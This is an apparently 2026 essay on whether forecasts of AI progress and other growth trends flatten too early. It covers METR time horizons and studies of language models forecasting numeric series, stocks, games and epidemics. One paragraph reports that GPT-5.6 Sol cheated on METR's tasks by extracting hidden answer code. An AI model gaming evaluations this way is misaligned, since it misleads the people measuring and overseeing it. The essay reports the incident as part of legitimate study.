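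The errors differed by quantity here as well. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.

The 65% figure comes from averaging the predictions by category. Seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so averaging all fifteen individually gives a higher figure of 75%, with a median of 84%. The graders also wrote the scenario, so their choice of the less flattering method makes the grading a bit more credible.

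### METR's time horizon

Percentage scores have to flatten as they approach 100%, so they are poorly suited to studying whether people predict flattening too early. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without a ceiling called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and gave o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

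METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

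Here h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model would succeed at a third of four-hour tasks and two-thirds of one-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be half an hour.

The measure describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model works on it, since models usually finish much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of an employee who already knows the code.

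From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is a little more than threefold a year. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated this trend and predicted that within five years AI systems would automate many software tasks that take people a month. Growth has since been faster. The best model's horizon was about five hours at the end of 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) and about 12 hours in February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), has longer tasks in the test set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. If this pace continued, models would reach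 month-long tasks by the middle of 2027, almost three years before the end of the five-year window.

The exact values are less reliable than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and the newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Too few of the old tasks were long enough to give precise estimates. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of 228 took people 16 hours or more, and METR has labelled readings above 16 hours unreliable since May.

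Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR endorsed none of its three estimates of the model's horizon, which were about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those runs were left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

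Two outside analyses examined whether the growth in time horizons could be an artefact. One, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including attempts that people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would also affect the doubling time.

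The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes turned out to be almost equally hard for models, so the horizon could rise quickly through that range without much improvement in ability. This may exaggerate some of the earlier growth. But the horizon has been above 30 minutes since o3, and difficulty rises fairly steadily above that point, so this effect can't explain the rapid growth of the last year and a half.

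### A forecast that aged in weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR who came third in the AI Digest survey, made new forecasts on 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of the year. She thought growth might have sped up, so she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

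By March she was calling this "much too conservative" in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours and had solved, at least once, 14 of 19 software tasks that took people more than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

A work week is about 40 hours, so the November reading is well above Cotra's January median and about at the top of her range, but well below 100 hours. METR changed its tasks in between and newer models have come out since, so neither forecast can be judged conclusively yet. For now, the January forecast seems too low and the correction too high. The January forecast doesn't fit well with the theory that people damp trends, since Cotra deliberately forecast faster growth than the historical trend and was still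 too low. The growth rate had changed, and a few months of data weren't enough to show by how much.

She did better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In January she forecast a top score of 169 for the end of 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has scored 166. Two newer models have since scored higher.

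Cotra's longer-range work also set at least one important input too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes John Crox's analysis of two models of AI timelines, Cotra's from 2020 and a later one by Tom Davidson. Both models underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

### Exponential growth or a plateau?

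Some researchers think that the exponential trend was never well established. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's data on 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted an S-curve to them:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the speed and timing of growth. METR had said that such a fit would put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, far in the future. Ge and colleagues' fit put it at 6 June 2025, which was already in the past.

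They also proposed a reason. In their second model, a system's horizon is the product of two technologies:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

The term b is the capability of the base model, and r is the contribution of reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. For models without this training, r is zero. Each term follows its own S-curve. Suppose that better base models triple the horizon and then stall, and that reasoning then triples it again. The horizon keeps multiplying as if it followed a single exponential, although each technology levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced S-curves. Growth ends when the last technology matures and nothing replaces it.

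The forecast's estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026, then levels off while METR's keeps rising.

METR objects to such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The result also depends on the fitting method. Ge and colleagues fitted the simple S-curve by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR used its logarithm. With raw values, GPT-2's horizon is so small that the curve can miss it by a factor of ten and barely increase the total error. The fit then depends mostly on the last few models, and a few consecutive points often look like a straight line. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's curve (27 against 340), but METR's curve was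 not fitted to minimize that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They describe the plateau as a plausible alternative and don't claim to have refuted exponential growth.

Later data do not fit the simple S-curve well. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of around two hours, implies a ceiling of about four hours. Opus 4.6 was released in the same month as the paper, and the lower end of the confidence interval for its horizon was above five hours.

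Linear growth, which Ge and colleagues also mention as a possibility, fares badly too. A straight line from o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.5 at the end of that year would reach about ten hours in November 2026, a quarter of a work week. The two-technology model is harder to judge because its plateau was not due to start until the summer of 2026 and measurements have become so noisy. Still, METR's November update found no break in the exponential trend. The model also allowed for new breakthroughs, so its defenders could say that one arrived. That exception makes the forecast difficult to refute, but also of little use for planning.

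Extending METR's original trend would also have been too cautious. Starting from five hours at the end of 2025, a doubling every seven months gives about 16 hours a year later. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, recognized that growth had sped up to about tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. As of November it had not slowed, though the forecast covers another year.

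### Test results and ordinary work

The same forecasts can look too bold when judged by what AI does outside tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that the best model as of 1 September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. His central estimates are about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, so the projected horizon is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than projected.

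Naam's comparison doesn't show that anyone misforecast METR's measure. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check, and it has reported for some time that models do worse on messier work. But many readers use the chart to predict what AI will do in a company, and for them the difference between METR's tasks and messier work matters a lot. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

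People have most clearly predicted flattening too early where growth had no nearby ceiling, as with solar capacity, AI revenue and, recently, the time horizon of AI models. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about AI, and *AI 2027* overestimated the overall pace of AI progress in 2025. Text about technology contains confident predictions of both kinds, often about the same trend. A language model that imitates its sources could learn to predict flattening too early from the IEA and to predict too much growth from AI forecasters. The error it makes could then depend on which source the question leads it to imitate.

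## Noisy series and steady trends: what models do

A bare list of numbers, with no mention of solar panels or AI, gives a model few clues about whose forecasts to imitate. Asking a model to continue such a list also most closely matches the experiments in which people extended a chart.

### From digits to a forecast

*Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can forecast a series without training for the task. The researcher writes the past values as text, separated by commas, and the model continues the text with more numbers.

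The main obstacle is the way a model's software splits numbers into tokens. The software for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing a single digit can produce a completely different split. Gruver and colleagues therefore put spaces between the digits to make each one a separate token. Meta's Llama 2 already handles digits separately, and the extra spaces made its forecasts worse.

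The model then generates each number digit by digit. If the series is near 150, the model might draw a 1, a 5, a 3, and then a comma, which ends the number. Every later number depends on the ones already drawn, so each continuation is one possible future of the series. Gruver and colleagues drew about 20 continuations per series, used the median at each time step as the forecast, and computed quantiles from the same continuations.

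The way researchers scale a series can flatten a forecast even if the model has no tendency to flatten trends. Researchers scale large values down to save tokens. If they scaled each series so that its highest value was 1, the model would never see a number above 1 and might treat 1 as a ceiling. Gruver and colleagues instead set a percentile below the maximum to 1, so that some of the values shown have an extra digit and the model can produce larger ones.

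The median can hide growth too. Suppose 12 of 20 continuations stay at 100 and the other 8 climb to 200. The median is 100, the mean is 140 and the 90% quantile is 200. Someone who sees only the median will think the model predicts no growth, although it gave growth a 40% chance.

On several collections of real series, GPT-3 or the largest Llama 2 model had the lowest or second-lowest average error compared with conventional forecasting methods. Gruver and colleagues attribute this accuracy to a preference for simple and repetitive patterns, which suits series with a yearly or weekly cycle. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3. They attribute that to how GPT-4 splits numbers into tokens and to its post-training, which probably made its probabilities less reliable.

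An assistant that can run code can instead write a short program that fits a curve to the data and extends it. The arithmetic is then exact, and any bias lies in the choice of curve. For the series 10, 20, 40, 80, a fitted straight line gives 95 as the next value, an exponential gives 160, and an S-curve with a low ceiling gives a value well below 160. The experiments below mostly test direct answers, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made with code.

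### Accuracy on ordinary series

Later tests of direct answers gave less favorable results. *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared language models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, all now outdated, with simple linear models fitted only to the series in the prompt. The table shows average absolute errors on a standard collection of real series, where lower is better.

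| Forecaster | Original series | Random noise added | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Linear model | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the linear model on the original series, but slightly worse by squared error. Squared error penalizes large misses more heavily, so GPT-4 probably made a few more of them. Damaging the data hurt most of the language models but hardly affected the linear model.

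The effect was stronger on artificial curves. GPT-4 continued clean mathematical curves almost perfectly, but its error rose sharply when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to curves on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that small would be invisible on most charts. Park and colleagues suspect that tokens exaggerate small differences, since 0.499 and 0.501 are nearly equal but differ in all three decimal digits. A longer history improved the linear model a lot but helped the language models only slightly. Smoothing out the noise beforehand also made little difference.

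Noise pushes people's forecasts toward the growth they are used to. Park and colleagues measured the size of the forecast errors but not their sign, so we can't tell from their results whether noise has the same effect on models.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Time Series Forecasting with LLMs*, looked for the kinds of series that suit language models. They split each series into a trend T, a seasonal pattern S and a remainder R, and measured the strength of the trend as

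$$Q_T = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(T + R)}$$

A value near 1 means the remainder is small compared with the trend. The formula for the strength of the seasonal pattern is the same, with S in place of T.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the models forecast better when trends and seasonal patterns are strong, but their figures give little support for the claim about trends. Over ten real series, the correlation between GPT-4's percentage error and the strength of the trend was −0.02. The correlation with seasonal strength was −0.68, but this depends on a single series of sunspot numbers, on which GPT-4's average error was 334%. Over the other nine series, the correlation is only about −0.16. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero, as sunspot numbers often are, so the 334% partly reflects the choice of measure.

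Their evidence on recent values is more convincing. They added noise to each tenth of a series in turn, from beginning to end, and had GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro forecast from the altered series. Noise near the end clearly increased the errors, while noise near the beginning had little effect. For some strongly seasonal series, the first 80% or more of the data hardly mattered. Relying on the latest values is often sensible, but it can distort the forecast if those values are unusual.

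*Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023) compared five chatbots with 123 business students who had all taken a forecasting course. The students saw 24 sales series from an Australian food manufacturer, each with 24 past values, and forecast the next value in each. The chatbots received the same information as text. GPT-3.5's average error was about 15 percentage points larger than the students', and Llama 2's was about 9 points larger. GPT-4's was 0.7 points larger, but that difference was not reliable. Each chatbot counted as only one participant, so GPT-4 could have been several points better or worse than the students.

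This comparison provides even less evidence about flattening. Every forecaster also saw a statistical model's forecast and whether the product would be on promotion, so the task was largely to adjust an existing forecast. The task covered only one period ahead, and Abolghasemi and colleagues scored absolute error, which again doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low.

None of these studies tests models directly for trend damping, as Harvey and Reimers did with people, so they don't show whether current models damp a steady trend. A researcher could easily test this by showing a model straight lines with different slopes and amounts of noise, starting a new conversation for each line so that the other lines couldn't influence the answer.

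### Series that return to an average

Researchers have measured the direction of the error more carefully for series without a trend. Bini and colleagues repeated Afrouzi and colleagues' experiments with six language models in place of people. They generated 100 AR(1) series at each of six levels of persistence ρ, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a random walk, which has no average to return to). The random shocks had a standard deviation of 20.

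A model first received a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next two. The researchers then revealed one more value, showed an updated chart and asked again, for five rounds in total. They kept the whole conversation in the prompt, so the model could take its earlier answers into account. They described the series to the model only as a "stable random process".

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash made the same error as people. Their forecasts implied more persistence than the series had, especially when the true persistence was low. The one-step-ahead forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly right at every level of persistence.

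Bini and colleagues attribute this to model size, because they class the first three models as smaller versions of the other three. That explanation is doubtful for the two OpenAI models. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 and scores higher on a general knowledge test (88.7 against 86.5), and their table doesn't list its size. If GPT-4o is more capable overall, then general capability doesn't guarantee better forecasts of a noisy series.

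Forecasts by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro five steps ahead also implied too much persistence, and the excess was again larger for less persistent series. People's long-range forecasts are also more biased than their short-range ones.

This long-range bias is easy to overestimate, however, because a large error in the implied persistence can correspond to a small error in the forecast. The regression on five-step forecasts estimates the fifth power of the persistence, so the researchers take the fifth root. Suppose the series is pure noise and the forecast keeps 1% of the latest deviation from the average, when it should keep none. The model then appears to expect a persistence of about 0.40, the fifth root of 0.01. Yet if the latest value is 20 above the average, the forecast is too high by only 0.2.

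In another version of the experiment, the instructions said that the series followed an AR(1) process and gave the formula, but apparently not the value of ρ. These instructions made the one-step forecasts of the three larger models worse, although they had made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information can overload a model. Another possibility is that the formula led the models to use a typical value of ρ instead of estimating it from the chart, which would produce the largest errors on the least persistent series.

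Bini and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by assigning the models a role, but they tested this only on the sixteen psychology questions, not on series. Telling all twelve models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximize expected utility raised the share of rational answers by about 4 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3 points on questions about beliefs, though the effect on beliefs was only weakly significant. Telling them to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by about 4 points on preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs.

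On three questions about gambles, adding a step-by-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor role didn't improve the answers. Adding a summary of known human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. These results suggest caution about simply telling a model to forecast rationally, but they may not carry over to forecasting series.

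On AR(1) series, GPT-4o and the other two smaller models over-extrapolated, which is the opposite of excessive mean reversion. Their forecasts returned to the average too slowly.

But a model that overreacts to noise can still flatten a trend, because one mistaken assumption can cause both errors. Suppose a forecaster assumes that in every series, 70% of the latest value's distance from the average will remain in the next value. On pure noise, this overreacts to the latest value. On the series 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, the average is 55 and the latest value is 45 above it, so the forecast is 55 + 0.7 × 45 = 86.5, while a straight line gives 110. Hardly anyone would forecast this crudely, but people do overreact to noise and damp steep trends, so a model that had learned their habits could do the same.

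### Rankings of stocks

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested models on real data with little or no trend. Weekly stock returns (percentage changes in price) tend to reverse slightly, so a stock that has just done well will, on average, do a little worse than others in the following weeks.

The human forecasts came from Forcerank, a website where people competed to rank ten stocks by their returns over the coming week. Chen and colleagues used 1,283 of these contests, each with about 12 participants on average. They gave GPT-4o the previous 12 weekly returns of the same ten stocks, without names or dates, and asked for a ranking. Then they estimated how much each past return affected the forecast:

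$$\text{rank}_{i,t+1} = \gamma_0 + \sum_{s} \beta_s\, \text{return}_{i,t-s} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here i is the stock, t is the latest week and s is the number of weeks before it. The best rank is 10, so a positive β means a higher return in that week led to a more optimistic forecast.

For people, the coefficients for the 12 weeks were positive, mostly reliably so, and the latest week's was the largest, at about three times that of the week before. GPT-4o's forecasts relied even more on the latest week, with a coefficient more than ten times that of the previous week. Actual returns showed the usual reversals, so the stocks that people and GPT-4o ranked higher tended to do worse.

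Chen and colleagues also combined the strength and recency of these effects into a single measure of extrapolation, which was 38.0 for GPT-4o and 12.2 for people. This probably exaggerates the difference. The human rankings were averaged over several participants, which pulls the ranks toward the middle and makes every coefficient smaller. People also knew the companies and could follow the news, so past returns explained only about 4% of the variation in their rankings, compared with 35% for GPT-4o. The effect of returns fell more steeply from the latest week to the one before for GPT-4o than for people, which is better evidence that GPT-4o overreacted more.

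GPT-4o's overall pattern is human-like, but people reacted more strongly to losses than to gains, while GPT-4o reacted most strongly to recent gains. Relabelling the same numbers from weekly returns to quarterly changes in cash flow hardly changed the model's rankings, which suggests that the pattern isn't specific to stocks.

GPT-4o could have recognized some of the anonymous returns and recalled what happened next. Chen and colleagues checked this with 1,892 new contests from before and after its knowledge cutoff in December 2023. The coefficient on the latest return was 23.3 before the cutoff and 25.6 after, so memory of the outcomes doesn't explain the overreaction.

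They then gave GPT-4o 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. Its answers again depended most on the latest month. OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar answers, with correlations of about 0.7 with GPT-4o's. Qwen3-32B, a model from 2025, also overreacted in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same year, is the newest model in any of these experiments but is still several generations old, so newer models may behave differently.

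GPT-4o also adjusted very little to the process that generated the returns. Chen and colleagues replaced the market returns with simulated ones whose persistence ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. A negative value means that good and bad months tend to alternate. The coefficient on the latest return was 6.6 at a persistence of 0.9, 6.4 at zero and 5.9 at −0.9.

It should have changed far more. At a persistence of 0.9, a return 1 point above average implies about 4.2 extra points over the next six months. At zero it implies no extra points, and at −0.9 it implies about 0.2 points fewer. Twelve values are too few to measure persistence precisely, so part of the error is understandable. But even with 12 values, a series that switches between good and bad nearly every month looks very different from one that stays high or low for months.

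Changing the instructions helped only partly. Asking GPT-4o to apply a suitable model lowered the coefficient on the latest month's return from 9.2 to 7.6. Giving it a summary of research showing that investors expect recent returns to continue lowered the coefficient further, to 6.2. General requests to reason step by step or avoid human biases had little effect.

### Prices and returns

These rankings show how the model responds to recent values, but not whether it expects too much growth overall. To measure that, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for a randomly chosen stock and asked for the next month's return. They did this for 500 combinations of stock and month and got 485 usable answers. The average forecast was 2.0%, while the past returns in the prompts averaged 1.38% and the actual returns averaged 1.12%.

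A stock's average monthly return is roughly the slope of its price in percentage terms, so this comparison resembles a test of trend damping. By that standard, GPT-4o anti-damped on average, with a ratio of about 1.45. The excess was largest for stocks with low past returns and shrank as past returns rose. People show a similar pattern when they extend straight lines, but they damp the steepest ones. GPT-4o's forecasts stayed above the past average even for the stocks with the highest past returns.

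Moving forecasts somewhat toward a typical return is reasonable here, because monthly returns vary so much that ten years of data give a stock's true average only to within about a percentage point. But that would justify forecasts below the highest past averages and above the lowest, not above nearly all of them.

The excess was much greater over a longer horizon. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 4.11%. Compounded monthly, that rate would turn $100 into about $12,600 in ten years, compared with about $520 at the past average of 1.38%. The forecasts might have been lower if the question had asked for the final amount, since a monthly rate of 4% may obscure how large the total growth would be.

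GPT-4o nevertheless underestimated how often very high returns occur. Chen and colleagues asked it for a low value that the return had a 10% chance of falling below and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The return was above the high value in 19.3% of cases and below the low value in 11.4%. The same forecasts were therefore too optimistic on average and too cautious about the best outcomes. Testing only the average or only the 90% quantile would have revealed just one of these biases.

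The direction also depended on the chart format. For the same 500 cases, Chen and colleagues drew the past year as either a line of prices or bars of monthly returns. GPT-4o's forecasts were above the historical average return with the bars and below it with the line, a difference of about 1.8 percentage points a month. Asking for a future price rather than a future return made little difference. Earlier experiments had found the opposite effect of chart format in people, who expected lower returns when they saw bars.

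Of these experiments, the one with price lines comes closest to showing trend damping in a language model, because a forecast return below the historical average implies that the price will rise more slowly than before. The evidence is still indirect, since Chen and colleagues averaged over many rising and falling stocks and did not sort them by the slope of the line. GPT-4o also still favoured recent winners when it ranked stocks from price charts, although less strongly than when it used numbers. It could therefore overreact to the latest movements in a price chart and still expect too little growth overall.

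## Fast-growing series that may turn

Stock returns have almost no trend, so forecasts of them reveal little about how models forecast exponential growth, where people's forecasts are furthest off. In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger ran the most direct test of language models on such growth. At long range, the more capable models forecast worse than the weaker ones, mainly because they extended the growth too far. This looks like the opposite of the human bias, but many forecasts in the same data were much too low, so the direction of the error is less clear than the main result suggests.

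### Forecasts of a strategy game

Some of the evidence comes from *ForecastBench-Sim*, a June 2026 paper in which language models forecast games of Freeciv. In this open-source game, modelled on Civilization, computer-controlled nations found cities, collect gold, develop technologies and fight each other. The researchers run a game to turn 60 and write a report of about 300 lines on each nation's state, its history in five-turn steps, and the main events. A model reads the report and forecasts quantities such as a nation's gold or number of cities at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270, giving five quantiles from 10% to 90% for each forecast. The game then continues, and the researchers grade the forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

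In one of these games, a nation's treasury grew from 50 gold at the start to 261 at turn 60, including a rise from 220 to 261 in the last five turns. If it kept growing at that rate, about 19% every five turns, it would hold about 340,000 gold by turn 270. The benchmark uses a range of 2,000 for treasury values when scaling scores.

Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each test used up to 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo (which scores 114) to Claude Opus 4.6 (155). GPT-6 Astra scores 166, so the tested models are well behind current ones. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between capability and accuracy, which is +1 if a more capable model always forecasts better and −1 if it always forecasts worse.

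The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. Misreading the reports can't explain much of this, because the models made almost no mistakes on questions about the state of the game at turn 60.

The reversal came from quantities that can fall. In 91% of the games, a treasury ended more than 40% below its peak, and territory, population and the number of cities each declined in 35% to 48% of games. At 210 turns, the correlation was −0.46 for treasuries, −0.36 for territory, and about −0.1 for population and cities. It was +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and +0.12 for a nation's overall score. Only the treasury result is statistically reliable by itself. When Merrill and colleagues pooled just territory, population and cities, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.26, which could be due to chance.

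The pattern doesn't depend on any one company's models. Among OpenAI's ten models, the correlation for the four quantities that can fall was −0.80. The panel contained many closely related models, such as three sizes of GPT-5, so Merrill and colleagues drew 10,000 random panels with only one model from each of 16 release families. The correlation at 210 turns was negative in all 10,000.

The game has no good human comparison. In a pilot study, ten people answered 24 of its questions, and their average forecast did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The game results can therefore show how models differ from each other, but not whether models flatten growth more or less than people do.

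### Simulated epidemics

A game has too many moving parts to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues also simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered. Each day,

$$\text{new infections} = \beta\,\frac{S\,I}{N}, \qquad \text{recoveries} = \gamma I$$

At first S nearly equals N, so the number of infected people grows by a constant percentage. With β = 0.30 and γ = 0.15, it grows by 15% a day. Growth ends when enough people have had the disease (half the population in this example) or when something lowers β. In each simulation, an intervention cut β by 30% to 70% at some point between day 70 and day 149.

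Merrill and colleagues gave the models the first 60 daily counts of new infections, with some noise and no label, and asked for forecasts up to 210 days ahead. The counts contained no sign of the intervention. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. For comparison, they also used series that grew in a straight line, suffered the same kind of drop and then returned to the line, and the correlation was +0.61. When the series never recovered from the drop, the correlation was +0.70.

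So a sudden drop isn't enough to make stronger models do worse. The series also has to have been growing faster than a straight line, which makes sense because extrapolating that kind of growth can produce much larger errors. A line that rises by 60 in 60 steps will rise by another 210 in the next 210. An epidemic growing by 15% a day would become more than 5 trillion times as large over 210 days, but the simulated population has at most a million people.

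The models weren't told the size of the population or even that the numbers were infections. Still, hardly anything grows 5-trillion-fold in 210 steps, so a sensible forecaster would expect the growth to end, even without knowing when. The forecasts clearly should have flattened somewhat, and those from the more capable models flattened too little.

Merrill and colleagues did not test exponential growth that continues, because they expected no reversal in that case and thought it would add nothing to their explanation. But this case matters most for premature flattening, since a model that extends the growth would do well and one with the human bias would forecast too low. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a forecaster should expect a turn, but not whether models also expect one when growth continues.

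### Five quantiles and two outcomes

More capable models appear to have scored worse because they stretched their ranges too far upward, rather than because they gave narrow ranges around the wrong value. In the longest game forecasts, more capable models gave wider ranges (the rank correlation between capability and the distance from the 10% value to the 90% value was 0.73). The 90% values moved up with the growth curve, while outcomes fell below the 10% values about equally often for strong and weak models.

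Merrill and colleagues describe this as a shift of the upper tail, but the medians probably moved too. In the game, the distance from the 10% value to the median grew with capability (0.70) almost as consistently as the distance from the median to the 90% value (0.75).

Suppose a count has grown quickly to 100, and two forecasters give the same 10% quantile but different higher quantiles. The table shows the pinball loss of both forecasts if the trend reverses and the count falls to 60, and if growth continues and the count reaches 3,000.

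| Quantile | Cautious forecast | Loss at 60 | Loss at 3,000 | Steep forecast | Loss at 60 | Loss at 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 1 | 295 | 50 | 1 | 295 |
| 25% | 80 | 15 | 730 | 100 | 30 | 725 |
| 50% | 120 | 30 | 1,440 | 300 | 120 | 1,350 |
| 75% | 200 | 35 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 235 | 1,500 |
| 90% | 300 | 24 | 2,430 | 4,000 | 394 | 100 |
| Average | – | 21 | 1,399 | – | 156 | 794 |

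The steep forecast's loss is over seven times the cautious forecast's if growth breaks, with half of that loss coming from the 90% value, but it is far smaller than the cautious forecast's if growth continues. If these are the only two possible outcomes, the steep forecast is better on average whenever growth has more than about an 18% chance of continuing. A researcher who tests only series that broke won't see this advantage.

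But a forecast can be too steep for either outcome. If the 90% value were a million instead of 4,000, the average loss would be about 20,000 in both cases.

Both kinds of forecast seem to have occurred in the game. For the four quantities that can fall, outcomes 210 turns ahead exceeded the models' 90% values 39% of the time, when they should have done so only 10% of the time. More capable models came closer to the right frequency, so their higher values were often an improvement. Their average score was still worse because the overshoots were penalized so heavily.

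The direction of the error also varied by quantity. The June *ForecastBench-Sim* reports that about half of all treasury outcomes at the two longest horizons fell below the stated 10% value. So the forecasts were far too high for many treasuries, although the 90% values were too low across all four quantities.

### Why the Brier score reverses the ranking

On yes-or-no questions about the same games, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities at a certain turn, more capable models did better (correlation +0.45). Because these questions differed from the numerical ones, Merrill and colleagues also derived probabilities from the five quantiles. For each quantity and turn, they used the median outcome as the threshold, calculated the forecast probability of exceeding it, and computed the Brier score. For the quantities that can fall, the correlation with capability was +0.50 by the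 Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS, although both scores came from the same forecasts.

This can happen because the Brier score for a single threshold doesn't depend on how far the 90% value lies above that threshold. A model can therefore be good at judging whether a series will pass a threshold but very poor at judging how far past it the series might go.

In the measles data, the reversal held at all nine thresholds that Merrill and colleagues tried, from a count that 10% of outcomes fell below to a count that 90% fell below. Sixteen weeks ahead, more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55, but they had worse CRPS, with a correlation of −0.40.

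These results are consistent because CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all thresholds, including those far above nearly all of the outcomes. A forecast that leaves a 10% chance of more than a million cases gets a small penalty at every threshold up to a million, and those penalties add up. The penalty on the stronger models must therefore come mostly from counts that were almost never reached.

Which score matters depends on what the forecast is for. The stronger models would better serve an official who needs to know whether cases will exceed the number of hospital beds, but an official who orders enough supplies to cover their 90% value could order thousands of times too many. Merrill and colleagues recommend CRPS, or Brier scores at several high thresholds, because most tests of language-model forecasting use only yes-or-no questions and would miss such errors.

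### Model size and post-training

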